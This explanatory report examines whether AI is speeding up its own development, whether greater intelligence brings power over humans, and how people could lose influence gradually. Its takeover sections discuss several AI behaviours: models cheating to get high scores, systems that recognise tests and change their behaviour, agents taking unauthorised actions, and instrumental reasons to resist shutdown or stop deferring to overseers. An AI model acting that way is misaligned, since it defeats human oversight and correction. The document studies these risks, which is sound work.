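In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share was 26 per cent in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used Claude models to rate Claude's contribution.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

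Much of OpenAI's evidence comes from records of how its staff use coding agents. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time in total than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI output a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. But an agent can run all night without producing anything useful. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

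Success rates are more informative. OpenAI had an AI system classify researchers' sessions with agents by outcome and by how long the task would have taken a person, excluding sessions with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

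By OpenAI's own definition, the claim describes an assistant that people direct and often correct. The company has a commercial interest in making the claim, though *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that its chief scientist published at the same time a warning about the dangers of faster AI progress.

### Why time horizons no longer settle the matter

Outside the companies, the best-known measure of AI's ability to work alone is the time horizon devised by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and then has a model attempt them. The model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which its success rate is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

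To find this point, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, but its set has too few that are long enough for the strongest models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, gives METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview as "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. Beyond that length, an apparent jump or slowdown may reflect only which long tasks are in the set. Adding longer tasks is expensive because it requires paying skilled people to spend weeks on them.

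Other tests have also become too easy to measure further progress. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. Anthropic accepts that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. Most of them also use tasks that a computer can score, whereas a researcher often has to decide what is worth measuring.

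### A test on unpublished research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested that kind of judgement directly. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other asked how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike its training data. The agent worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use, additional computing power for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as conference reviewers.

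The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faults in their computing environment. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had not expected this. But the original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents started with reasonable ideas, similar to those the human authors had first tried, but gave them up after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other tested a few possible warning signals inside the model and, when those failed, concluded that no such signal would work. The reviewer Viet Nguyen called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents used less than half of their model budget. An AI reviewer inside the system did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision. The agents needed a new approach,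 but they responded by adding caveats to their drafts.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. These biases are unlikely to explain the result, since both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have been enough for rejection without review. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and agent software, both from OpenAI, they saw nearly all the same failures. They planned further tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

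This result is compatible with OpenAI's claim, because OpenAI's intern receives a well-defined task, while Kirgis and colleagues left the agents to define their own. Poor judgement about open questions may be a minor handicap if most progress in AI comes from thousands of small improvements to measurable quantities. Agents have already beaten expert humans at some tasks of this kind, including speeding up the training of small language models. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the leading companies' work consists of such improvements.

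### From more work to faster research

Evidence of a speed-up is weaker than evidence of automation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the available estimates. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's own staff reported a roughly fourfold gain with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. However, an influential 2025 study found that AI made software developers slower.

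Research progress grows more slowly than code output. If programming took half of a researcher's time and AI made it eight times faster, whole projects would go only about 1.8 times as fast. Something else then becomes the bottleneck. At Anthropic, it is already human review of code, according to the technology news site The Decoder. OpenAI reports that its researchers are running more experiments than ever, but notes that its computing power has also grown a great deal.

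Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety and capability report for a model it released in September 2026, found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress attributable to AI. This need not contradict the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Staff may overestimate how much time AI saves them, and AI may save time on parts of the work that were not delaying the rest.

### The threshold for self-amplification

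Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how large the speed-up would have to be for AI progress to amplify itself. They call this condition "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI progress gets faster even if the supply of human researchers, chips and other outside inputs stays fixed. They use "intelligence explosion" only for capability that reaches infinity in a finite time, which is much stricter than this report's use of the term.

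They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from the results of many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. The calculation follows a gain in capability around a loop:

1. More research effort produces better algorithms. In recent years algorithms have become about three times as efficient annually, which means that each year laboratories need only a third as much training compute to reach a given level of capability. Their staff and their chips for experiments have also roughly tripled each year. A 1 per cent increase in effort therefore eventually brings about a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms. In the growth model, this means that a/b is about 1.
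2. Better algorithms produce more capable AI. An improvement of about 15 per cent is worth one point on the index.
3. More capable AI adds to research effort. If one point adds more than 15 per cent, it leads to a gain of more than one further point, and progress accelerates.

Nobody has measured the last of these effects well, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If researchers became four times as productive over that range, their productivity rose by about 9 per cent per point, which is below the 15 per cent threshold. To reach the threshold, they would have had to become roughly ten times as productive.

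At 9 per cent, the loop would still multiply progress. If a laboratory gained an extra point by buying more chips, better research would add a little over half a point, then about a third of a point, and so on, bringing the total to a little over two points. Fast progress of this kind depends on a continuing supply of new chips and people.

The verdict is sensitive to how fast algorithms improve, and the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list vary widely. If effort triples each year in every case, the threshold moves as follows:

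| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Gain in research effort per point needed for self-amplification |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18 per cent |
| 3-fold | 15 per cent |
| 3.5-fold | 13 per cent |
| 10-fold | 7 per cent |

On the highest estimate, a gain of 9 per cent a point would mean that self-amplification had already begun. But that gain assumes a fourfold increase in productivity, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. A twofold increase would give only about 4 per cent a point, which is below the threshold in every row of the table. The table also assumes that research effort grows at a fixed rate, but OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had risen a hundredfold in six months. If total effort is growing faster than the table assumes, each unit of effort is achieving less and the threshold is higher.

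The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of each point to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. They therefore conclude that self-amplification had probably not started by September 2026 but could start soon. Because the inputs vary so much, the calculation is more useful for showing what to measure than for estimating how far away the threshold is.

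Crossing the threshold might also bring only a temporary burst of faster progress. If AI can improve only some of the steps in training a model, the others become a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad described. Better algorithms may need larger training runs to be fully effective, so a fixed supply of chips could stall progress too.

Acceleration could also be narrow. AI might improve rapidly at tasks a computer can check, such as programming, mathematics and tuning algorithms, but slowly at work that is hard to score. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than acceleration across the board. They add that narrow progress could spread to other areas, for example if a system optimizing a benchmark score discovered a much more efficient way of learning.

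Some forecasts about automated AI research concern whether AI will be able to do the work, and others concern how much faster progress will become. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance in May 2026 that an AI able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In a METR study from August 2025, participants instead estimated the chance that the combined growth of computing power and algorithmic efficiency would become three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among forecasters with strong records. Clark's estimate is compatible with the forecasters' because they concern different outcomes.

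### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

The most striking recent evidence of what AI can do in a field where results can be checked comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, states that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from a known and simple series, lie on a single line. These points govern how the prime numbers are distributed.

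Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in Hindustan Times, explains that a small program called the kernel checks each step against basic logical axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in the others.

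A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result. Volunteers had confirmed that the code compiled, that it proved the Riemann Hypothesis exactly as experts had already stated it in Mathlib, the standard Lean library, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reported that the main theorems depended on only three standard axioms. This matters because anyone can "prove" a theorem by adding an assumption that contains it.

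The length of the code caused some confusion. Alpöge had mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he later called the figure a joke. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version of about 76,000 lines by 25 November, and that a mathematician at the University of Waterloo found no errors in it. His written account of the ideas was 265 pages long and still incomplete.

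As far as anyone can tell, the proof is correct, though mathematicians do not yet fully understand it. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported in December that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for the problem. The institute's rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians.

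Lean cannot show how much of the work was Claude's, so the evidence for that is mainly Alpöge's own account. He says that he chose the general approach, which adapted a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, and that Claude then supplied crucial steps and "far outpaced me", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. He also admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reports two views of the work. Brian Conrey, a specialist on the problem, doubted that any human was about to find the proof, while the mathematician Nestor Guillen thought the exchange showed AI working "more like a tool". These views are compatible, because a tool that people direct may still do things they cannot.

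Eliezer Yudkowsky sees the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as a warning about AI self-improvement. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes him arguing that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. Yudkowsky adds that a week earlier forecasters had expected a solution in 2035.

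The proof counts against the idea that AI can only recombine what people already know, and the failed forecast is a reason to distrust confident predictions of slow progress in similar fields. Yudkowsky's further step depends on how testable AI research is. A laboratory can easily test whether a piece of code runs faster, but it may need months of scarce computing power to find out whether a new design improves the largest models. A mathematician can check a candidate proof in Lean without any such experiment.

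Better AI reviewers could narrow this difference. Kirgis and colleagues found that AI reviewers raised many of the same problems with the agents' papers as human experts did. If AI can reliably recognise good research, companies could use its judgements to train systems to produce such research. But both papers in that test were bad, so the AI reviewers might reject good papers too.

Cunningham and colleagues had predicted that a narrow acceleration would also produce mathematical breakthroughs, with much slower progress in messier fields. Since a narrow acceleration and a general intelligence explosion would both make such a proof more likely, we can't tell from the proof which of them is happening. It also doesn't show that AI research has become faster, let alone that the gains are growing.

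### How to recognise an explosion

Rapid progress alone is poor evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, because AI companies have also been adding staff and chips rapidly. Better evidence would be progress that speeds up while growth in staff and computing power stays level or slows. On the Epoch index, fast but steady progress adds about the same number of points each year, while an explosion would add more each year without a matching increase in staff or chips. If the yearly gain fell whenever companies bought fewer chips, that would suggest chips were still driving progress.

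However, anyone who waits for a visible acceleration might act too late. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, like the one epidemiologists use for diseases. It compares how strongly AI progress feeds back into AI research with how quickly further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. A laboratory could pass that point while its progress still looked ordinary, because each cycle takes time and the early gains are small.

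A company could detect this sooner by giving randomly chosen research teams an older or a newer model and comparing what they achieve with the same computing power. If a one-point advantage on the index repeatedly raised research output by more than the threshold, the feedback would be strong enough for self-amplification even if overall progress had not yet changed. Lines of code would be an inadequate measure of output because they omit the parts of research that may be slowing the rest. Companies would also have to publish what they spend on people, experiments and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on AI labour spending.

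The kind of improvement AI was making would also matter. Speeding up existing code can soon reach a limit, because a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Repeated discoveries of better architectures or ways of learning would be stronger evidence of a lasting acceleration, especially if they also improved AI's performance on work that computers cannot easily score. Tests like that of Kirgis and colleagues could track this, because the questions are new each time and agents, which scored 2 out of 6, have plenty of room to improve.

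## Whether greater intelligence brings power over humans

Even if AI research amplified itself and produced a superintelligence, the argument for staying ahead would still depend on its second step, that a party far more intelligent than another gains power over it. Turing gave no reason for this step, but Vinge supported it by comparing a superintelligence to a prisoner who thinks much faster than the jailers. Later writers have developed this step in more detail, and critics have found several places where it may fail.

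### The gorilla problem

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the best-known version of the comparison with other animals. In a passage quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, he writes that about ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that became human. Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet their survival now depends on what people decide about logging, hunting and nature reserves. The gorilla problem is whether humans can avoid a similar position after they build machines more intelligent than themselves.

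In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argues that intelligence gives humans power over other species and that humans will build machines with superhuman intelligence. He then asks how humans can keep power "forever" over machines much more powerful than they are. By power, he means the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. He told NDTV that, put this way, the question seems extraordinarily difficult to answer positively.

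Asking whether humans must stay ahead of AI to avoid subordination assumes that more intelligent machines would also be more powerful, which makes the question harder than it needs to be. The history of gorillas gives only limited support for that assumption. People have had brains of roughly their present size for some 300,000 years, but they posed little threat to gorillas for nearly all of that time. They became a threat once they had farms, guns and chainsaws, and societies large enough to supply them. An AI would not have to wait so long, since it would start with the knowledge and tools people have already built up. But unlike gorillas, who had no part in designing humans, people choose how to train an AI and what to connect it to.

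The comparison with gorillas better supports another point, that a more powerful species can ruin a weaker one without meaning to. People cleared much of the gorillas' forest for crops and timber without any hostility towards them.

### Bostrom's argument from ability to power

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered an AI far better than people at skills such as strategy, persuasion, technological research and economically productive work. Each of these skills helps an AI gain the others. It can buy more computing power with the money it earns, and persuade people to do what it cannot do itself. Bostrom thought such an AI might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for it to take complete control of the world.

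Ability alone does not lead to that conclusion. The full argument needs four premises:

- **Ability:** the AI is far better than people at the tasks through which one party gains power over another.
- **Goals:** it has aims that more power would serve, and that the people in charge would not let it pursue.
- **Access:** it can affect the world, through computer networks, machines or people who act on its suggestions.
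- **Opposition:** no government, company or rival AI stops it in time.

A chess program plans moves better than any human, but it has no aims beyond the game and can act only by moving pieces. Russell argues that machine intelligence cannot be measured on a single scale, because a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, and the reverse is true of a chess program. An AI could therefore surpass every mathematician and still be a poor politician. In 2026, AI advanced fastest at work that computers can check, which is weak evidence of how well it would handle strategy or persuasion against people trying to resist it.

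The opposition premise depends heavily on speed, since slower progress, as Thorstad noted, gives rivals and governments time to respond.

### The 2026 Hinton Lectures

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, hosts an annual series of public lectures on AI safety in Toronto. AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026) lists Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, as the lecturer for 9 to 11 November. Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. He joined the OpenAI Foundation's board that September but gave the lectures in a personal capacity.

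*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Hinton compared a human overseeing a far more intelligent system to a five-year-old overseeing an adult, and remarked that nature has few examples of less intelligent systems controlling more intelligent ones. Two such examples are the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but changes how a dog behaves, and a baby, whose crying can get its mother out of bed. They have these effects without supervising anyone, because of how the dog's brain works and what the mother cares about. This suggests that an AI's goals may matter more than people's ability to supervise it.

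In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". In a takeover, he explained, AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, as humans do today. A president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but said that a takeover would end human self-determination even if nobody died.

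He also said that no quantitative model or set of comparable past events could supply a probability, so any figure is a subjective opinion. Several of his own figures are in circulation, and they refer to different events:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| September | Catastrophic loss of control within one year | 4 per cent |
| September | Catastrophic loss of control within three years | 15 per cent |
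| 9 November | Takeover, if developers build AI by the fastest and easiest route | About even |
| 16 November | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down | 1 in 3 |
| 17 November | Takeover in the next year | About 10 per cent |

The September figures come from *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (Infobae, 2026), the one-in-three estimate from the podcast episode *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), and the last estimate from *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). A one-in-three chance that AI could overthrow a government is compatible with a one-in-ten chance that it will take over, since an AI with that ability might have no goal that calls for a takeover, or developers might slow down first.

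Hinton called Christiano's shorter timescale of 18 months terrifying and said he would pass the warning on to government leaders, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). Hinton's own estimates have varied. In December 2024, he put the risk of human extinction from AI within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent, but earlier that year he had said he thought the existential risk was above 50 per cent. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* notes that he also admits he was wrong in 2016 to expect AI to replace most radiologists within five years. The lectures show that two well-informed researchers are very worried, but their figures vary too much to serve as measurements.

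Part of Christiano's evidence came from several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents took unauthorised actions. He said these had caused "very small-scale harms", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. He added that within 6 to 18 months there might be AI systems that humanity would find very hard to defeat if they wanted to escape human control. The condition that they want to escape is Bostrom's premise about goals, which critics of the takeover argument attack first.

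### Whether an AI would have a reason to seek power

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people who fear a takeover confuse intelligence with a motive. Intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and the end has to come from somewhere else. Humans have both intelligence and a desire for dominance because they evolved through competition, but a machine could be intelligent without that desire. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued similarly in 2019 that the drive to dominate helps social animals compete with one another, and that an AI would have it only if somebody built it in.

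Hinton accepts the same distinction but reaches a different conclusion. He said in Toronto that being intelligent and "wanting what we want" are very different. If intelligence brings no particular goals, it brings no wish either to rule people or to treat them well. So it matters what an AI would do to achieve whatever goals it has.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, and Bostrom after him, that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, since both would help it achieve that goal. Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. Even with no love of life, the robot has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not then fetch the coffee. Russell adds in *If We Succeed* that the dangerous goals would be ones people had given the machine, because nobody can state completely and correctly what people want.

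Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version of this claim in 2021. For example, suppose a machine can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If its goal ranks the four outcomes at random, there is a 75 per cent chance that its favourite is one of those three. With 99 outcomes available by staying on, the chance would be 99 per cent. Under most possible goals, the machine therefore does best by staying on and keeping its options open.

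However, companies train their AI systems to be helpful rather than giving them random goals. A limited goal, such as fetching one cup of coffee before ten o'clock, also gives an AI little reason to take on the effort and risk of seizing power. In a public debate with Russell about the coffee example, LeCun said it would be very foolish to give a powerful machine such a goal without building in limits.

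A better argument for the goals premise starts from how companies train AI. Christiano argues that current methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. Penalties sometimes teach the models to cheat more cleverly. If he is right, training can produce a goal that nobody intended, and an AI with that goal would have a reason to gain control over whoever awards the scores. This evidence concerns present training methods, which could improve, and does not show that every intelligent machine must have such goals.

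Russell thinks designers could remove a machine's reason to resist shutdown by making it uncertain about what people want. Suppose such a machine has a plan with a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the machine lets its owner decide, and she always judges correctly, she stops the plan whenever it is bad, which raises the average to 6. The machine therefore serves her best by leaving her in control of the off switch.

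This result depends on her judgement. If she misjudges a share p of good plans and the same share of bad ones, letting her decide is worth 6 − 10p. When p is above 0.4, ignoring her would serve her better on average. People would probably misjudge a superintelligence's plans quite often, so even a machine that aimed only to serve their interests might stop deferring to them.

### Why the most intelligent people do not rule

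The most intelligent people do not govern everyone else, so intelligence alone does not bring power. In July 1945, the physicist Leo Szilard and about seventy other Manhattan Project scientists petitioned President Truman not to use the atomic bomb before Japan had a chance to surrender on publicly stated terms. Without some of these scientists, the bomb might not have existed, but their petition did not reach Truman before the bombing. The government had the money, factories and army that the scientists needed to build and deliver a bomb.

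Defenders of the takeover argument reply that people differ too little in intelligence for this to be a fair test. Even a genius has one body, sleeps at night and takes decades to train. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) points out that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. This does not mean computers think ten million times faster, but AI already writes text and code far faster than people do. Hinton adds that copies of an AI can instantly share what they learn. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's warning that the world could have billions of AI systems within four years, each better than the best humans at everything.

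The strongest point in this reply is that an AI can be copied, since Szilard's scientists would have been harder to ignore if there had been a billion of them. But every copy needs a chip and electricity, which somebody else owns. An AI therefore keeps its advantage in numbers only if the owners keep running the copies or it gets computing power without their consent. Szilard's example still matters because it shows that even indispensable experts can lack power when others control the resources they need.

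### How less capable people direct experts

Voters and their elected officials direct experts who know far more than they do about interest rates, vaccines and nuclear reactors. They can do so because the law gives the officials the final decision, rival experts can expose mistakes, and officials can dismiss an expert who ignores them. A very large gap in intelligence would affect each of these arrangements differently.

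People can keep legal authority over others who are far more capable if that authority is enforced for them. Louis XIV became king of France at four, and his mother and Cardinal Mazarin governed in his name. He kept the crown because adults with soldiers supported his claim, and he took over the government at 22. Unlike Louis, humans would not grow up to match a superintelligence. Their legal authority would last only as long as the soldiers, officials and machines that enforce the law obeyed them and not the AI.

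A rival AI of similar ability offers more hope, because it can find mistakes that no person would notice. Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding it. The small program at the centre of Lean checked 17 million lines of proof that no human had read in full. This works because a proof must follow exact rules. No such rules exist for advice about a war or a budget, so people would have to judge between two AI systems whose arguments they could not fully follow. Rival systems might also share the same faults if companies trained them in similar ways, or might gain more by cooperating with each other than by informing people.

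Dismissal is the weakest of these safeguards if people don't prepare for it in advance. Russell objected in *Scientific American* that those who propose simply switching off a superintelligence assume it is too stupid to have thought of that. To dismiss an AI, people must first notice that something is wrong, and Christiano warned in his third lecture that AI systems can recognise when people are testing them and change their behaviour (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). People must also agree to act and be able to manage without the system. They can prepare while AI is still limited, for example by keeping a replacement ready, but an AI far more capable than humans might still find a way round any preparation.

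### Institutions and physical means

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely mainly on the access premise being false. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people should focus on how much power an AI has rather than how intelligent it is. Power depends on what institutions allow a system to do, and institutions adopt new technology slowly when mistakes would be costly. An AI that had not proved reliable in minor tasks would not get important ones. Companies and governments could also limit its permissions, monitor it and build in ways to stop it, as engineers do with other dangerous systems.

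Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that greater intelligence always brings much greater ability. They predict that AI will not greatly outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting world events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Some tasks limit how much intelligence can help. In noughts and crosses, for example, a superintelligence cannot beat a child who has learned to force a draw. Politics is far more complicated, so the limit there could be well above what people can do, but Bostrom's argument assumes that there is still a large advantage to gain.

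Their account of access has two problems. Companies have a commercial reason to give agents more permissions, and OpenAI's agents ran for hours in 2026, which shows how quickly a company can hand over work. A good record in minor tasks is also weaker evidence that an AI can be trusted if it can tell when people are testing it. Careful institutions could allow for both problems, though competition makes it harder to be careful.

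Christiano replies that a capable AI could recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between governments, companies and the public. During an attempted shutdown, ordinary people might not know whether the problem came from the AI or from a government or company abusing it. The Spanish conquest of Mexico offers some support for this view. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later to an army made up mostly of his local allies, after smallpox had killed many of the city's defenders. The example shows that a party with few physical resources of its own can use other people's, though it is not evidence about the effects of greater intelligence, because Cortés was not more intelligent than the Aztecs.

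Physical dependence on people would still restrain an AI for some time. Data centres need power stations, spare parts and repair crews, so an AI that destroyed the people who provide them would soon stop running. Butler expected the machines to be kind for much the same reason. Until robots can do this work, an AI has more reason to keep people working than to kill them. This makes a violent takeover less likely but does not prevent a political one.

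Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published an article with members of the team behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. Both sides agreed that AI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed a strong form of AGI in the near future. Their disagreement is therefore more about whether such systems will arrive soon than about whether ordinary institutions could control them.

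### How long control must last

Russell's question includes the word "forever", so even a small yearly risk matters. If people have a 1 per cent chance each year of permanently losing control, they have about a 37 per cent chance of keeping it for a century. If the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent, they have about a 90 per cent chance of keeping control for a century, but only about 37 per cent for a thousand years. Any constant yearly risk makes a loss of control almost certain eventually.

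But the risk could fall over time. If it were 1 per cent a year for the first decade and then halved every ten years, people would have about an 82 per cent chance of keeping control permanently. Russell's question could therefore have a positive answer if people learn to control AI faster than AI becomes harder to control. Nobody knows whether they can, and an intelligence explosion would leave them less time to learn.

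These objections refute the claim that superior intelligence guarantees power. That claim requires the premises about goals, access and opposition to hold for every superintelligence, and people can influence all three. The objections do not refute the weaker claim that a large gap in intelligence would make human control insecure. People could no longer rely on understanding an AI's plans or on defeating it in a conflict. They would depend on its goals, limits they had set in advance and other AI systems, and would find it hard to tell whether any of these was failing.

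The weaker claim justifies serious concern about building a superintelligence, but it does not show that humans must be more capable than AI to avoid subordination. Better training, stricter limits on access or slower development could also make human control more secure. The claim covers only an AI that acts against people's wishes. People could also lose their influence by willingly handing over work and decisions, even if no AI seeks power.

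## How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their societies even if no AI tried to seize it. Companies, governments and individuals would replace people with AI one task at a time, usually for good reasons, until people had little influence left. This could happen without a sudden jump in ability or an AI with its own goals, so most objections to the takeover argument do not apply. The argument depends instead on a claim about why institutions serve people.

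### Institutions that need people

People influence institutions openly when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence because institutions need them. A government that wants taxes and soldiers has to keep its people healthy, educated and fairly willing to cooperate, and a company has to offer terms that workers and customers will accept. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter more than votes, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it. If AI did the work, generated the tax revenue and staffed the army, institutions would lose this reason to serve people.

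Kulveit and colleagues support this claim by citing Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their citizens as they came to rely on them. Rulers who wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. This can't be the whole explanation, since many states protect people who neither work nor fight, such as the severely disabled. But the voters and relatives who demanded that protection were people the state needed, so we can't tell from history how well concern for others would hold up without their support.

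### The economy, culture and the state

Pay for labour accounts for about 60 per cent of US output, and consumer spending for about 70 per cent. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money, and because she has earned some herself. If AI replaced most workers, money would no longer go mainly to them, and companies would have less reason to make what those people want.

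Companies would have strong reasons to replace human experts with AI, since copying an AI costs far less than training an expert. A company that insisted on human approval of every decision might lose customers to a faster rival. Expecting automation can also speed it up. If students stop training as translators because they expect AI to do the work, employers will have fewer translators to hire and will need the AI sooner.

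In culture, people have limited the spread of harmful ideas without intending to, because a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. Once AI systems write, recommend and respond to one another's work, an idea could spread without human carriers. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its conversations online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was small, and people did most of the spreading. Culture is the most speculative part of the argument, partly because culture also shapes what people want, so it is hard to tell a loss of influence from a change of mind.

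The state depends on people to enforce its decisions as well as to pay for them. Soldiers and police can refuse an order, and a government that mistreats too many people risks a revolt. Automated forces might never refuse, and AI surveillance could help a government stop protests before they grow.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may live at least as comfortably as they do today, but their share of influence shrinks. In the absolute case, people can no longer secure their basic needs or freedoms.

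| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People grow richer, but most activity serves the running of AI systems | AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, and necessities become unaffordable |
| Culture | Human art flourishes at the edge of a culture that AI mostly produces | AI-made content manipulates people for purposes they cannot follow |
| State | Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to draft and interpret the law | The state treats people as a nuisance and suppresses opposition |

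Relative disempowerment could be hard to recognise, because growth might be high and crime low. It also would not necessarily mean subordination. People could hand most of their country's work to AI and remain in charge, as long as they could still take the work back in practice.

### How losses spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can influence the other institutions people might use to restrain them. The state can regulate companies, for example, but companies can also influence the state. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape government policy and public attitudes. A company that grew rich by replacing workers with AI could similarly pay for lobbying and advertising, win looser rules and grow richer still.

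Replacing people's lost wages can also weaken their political influence. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income. People can still buy what they need, but the government no longer relies on their taxes, so it has less reason to listen to them. Because they now depend on its payments, it can also pressure them by threatening to cut them off.

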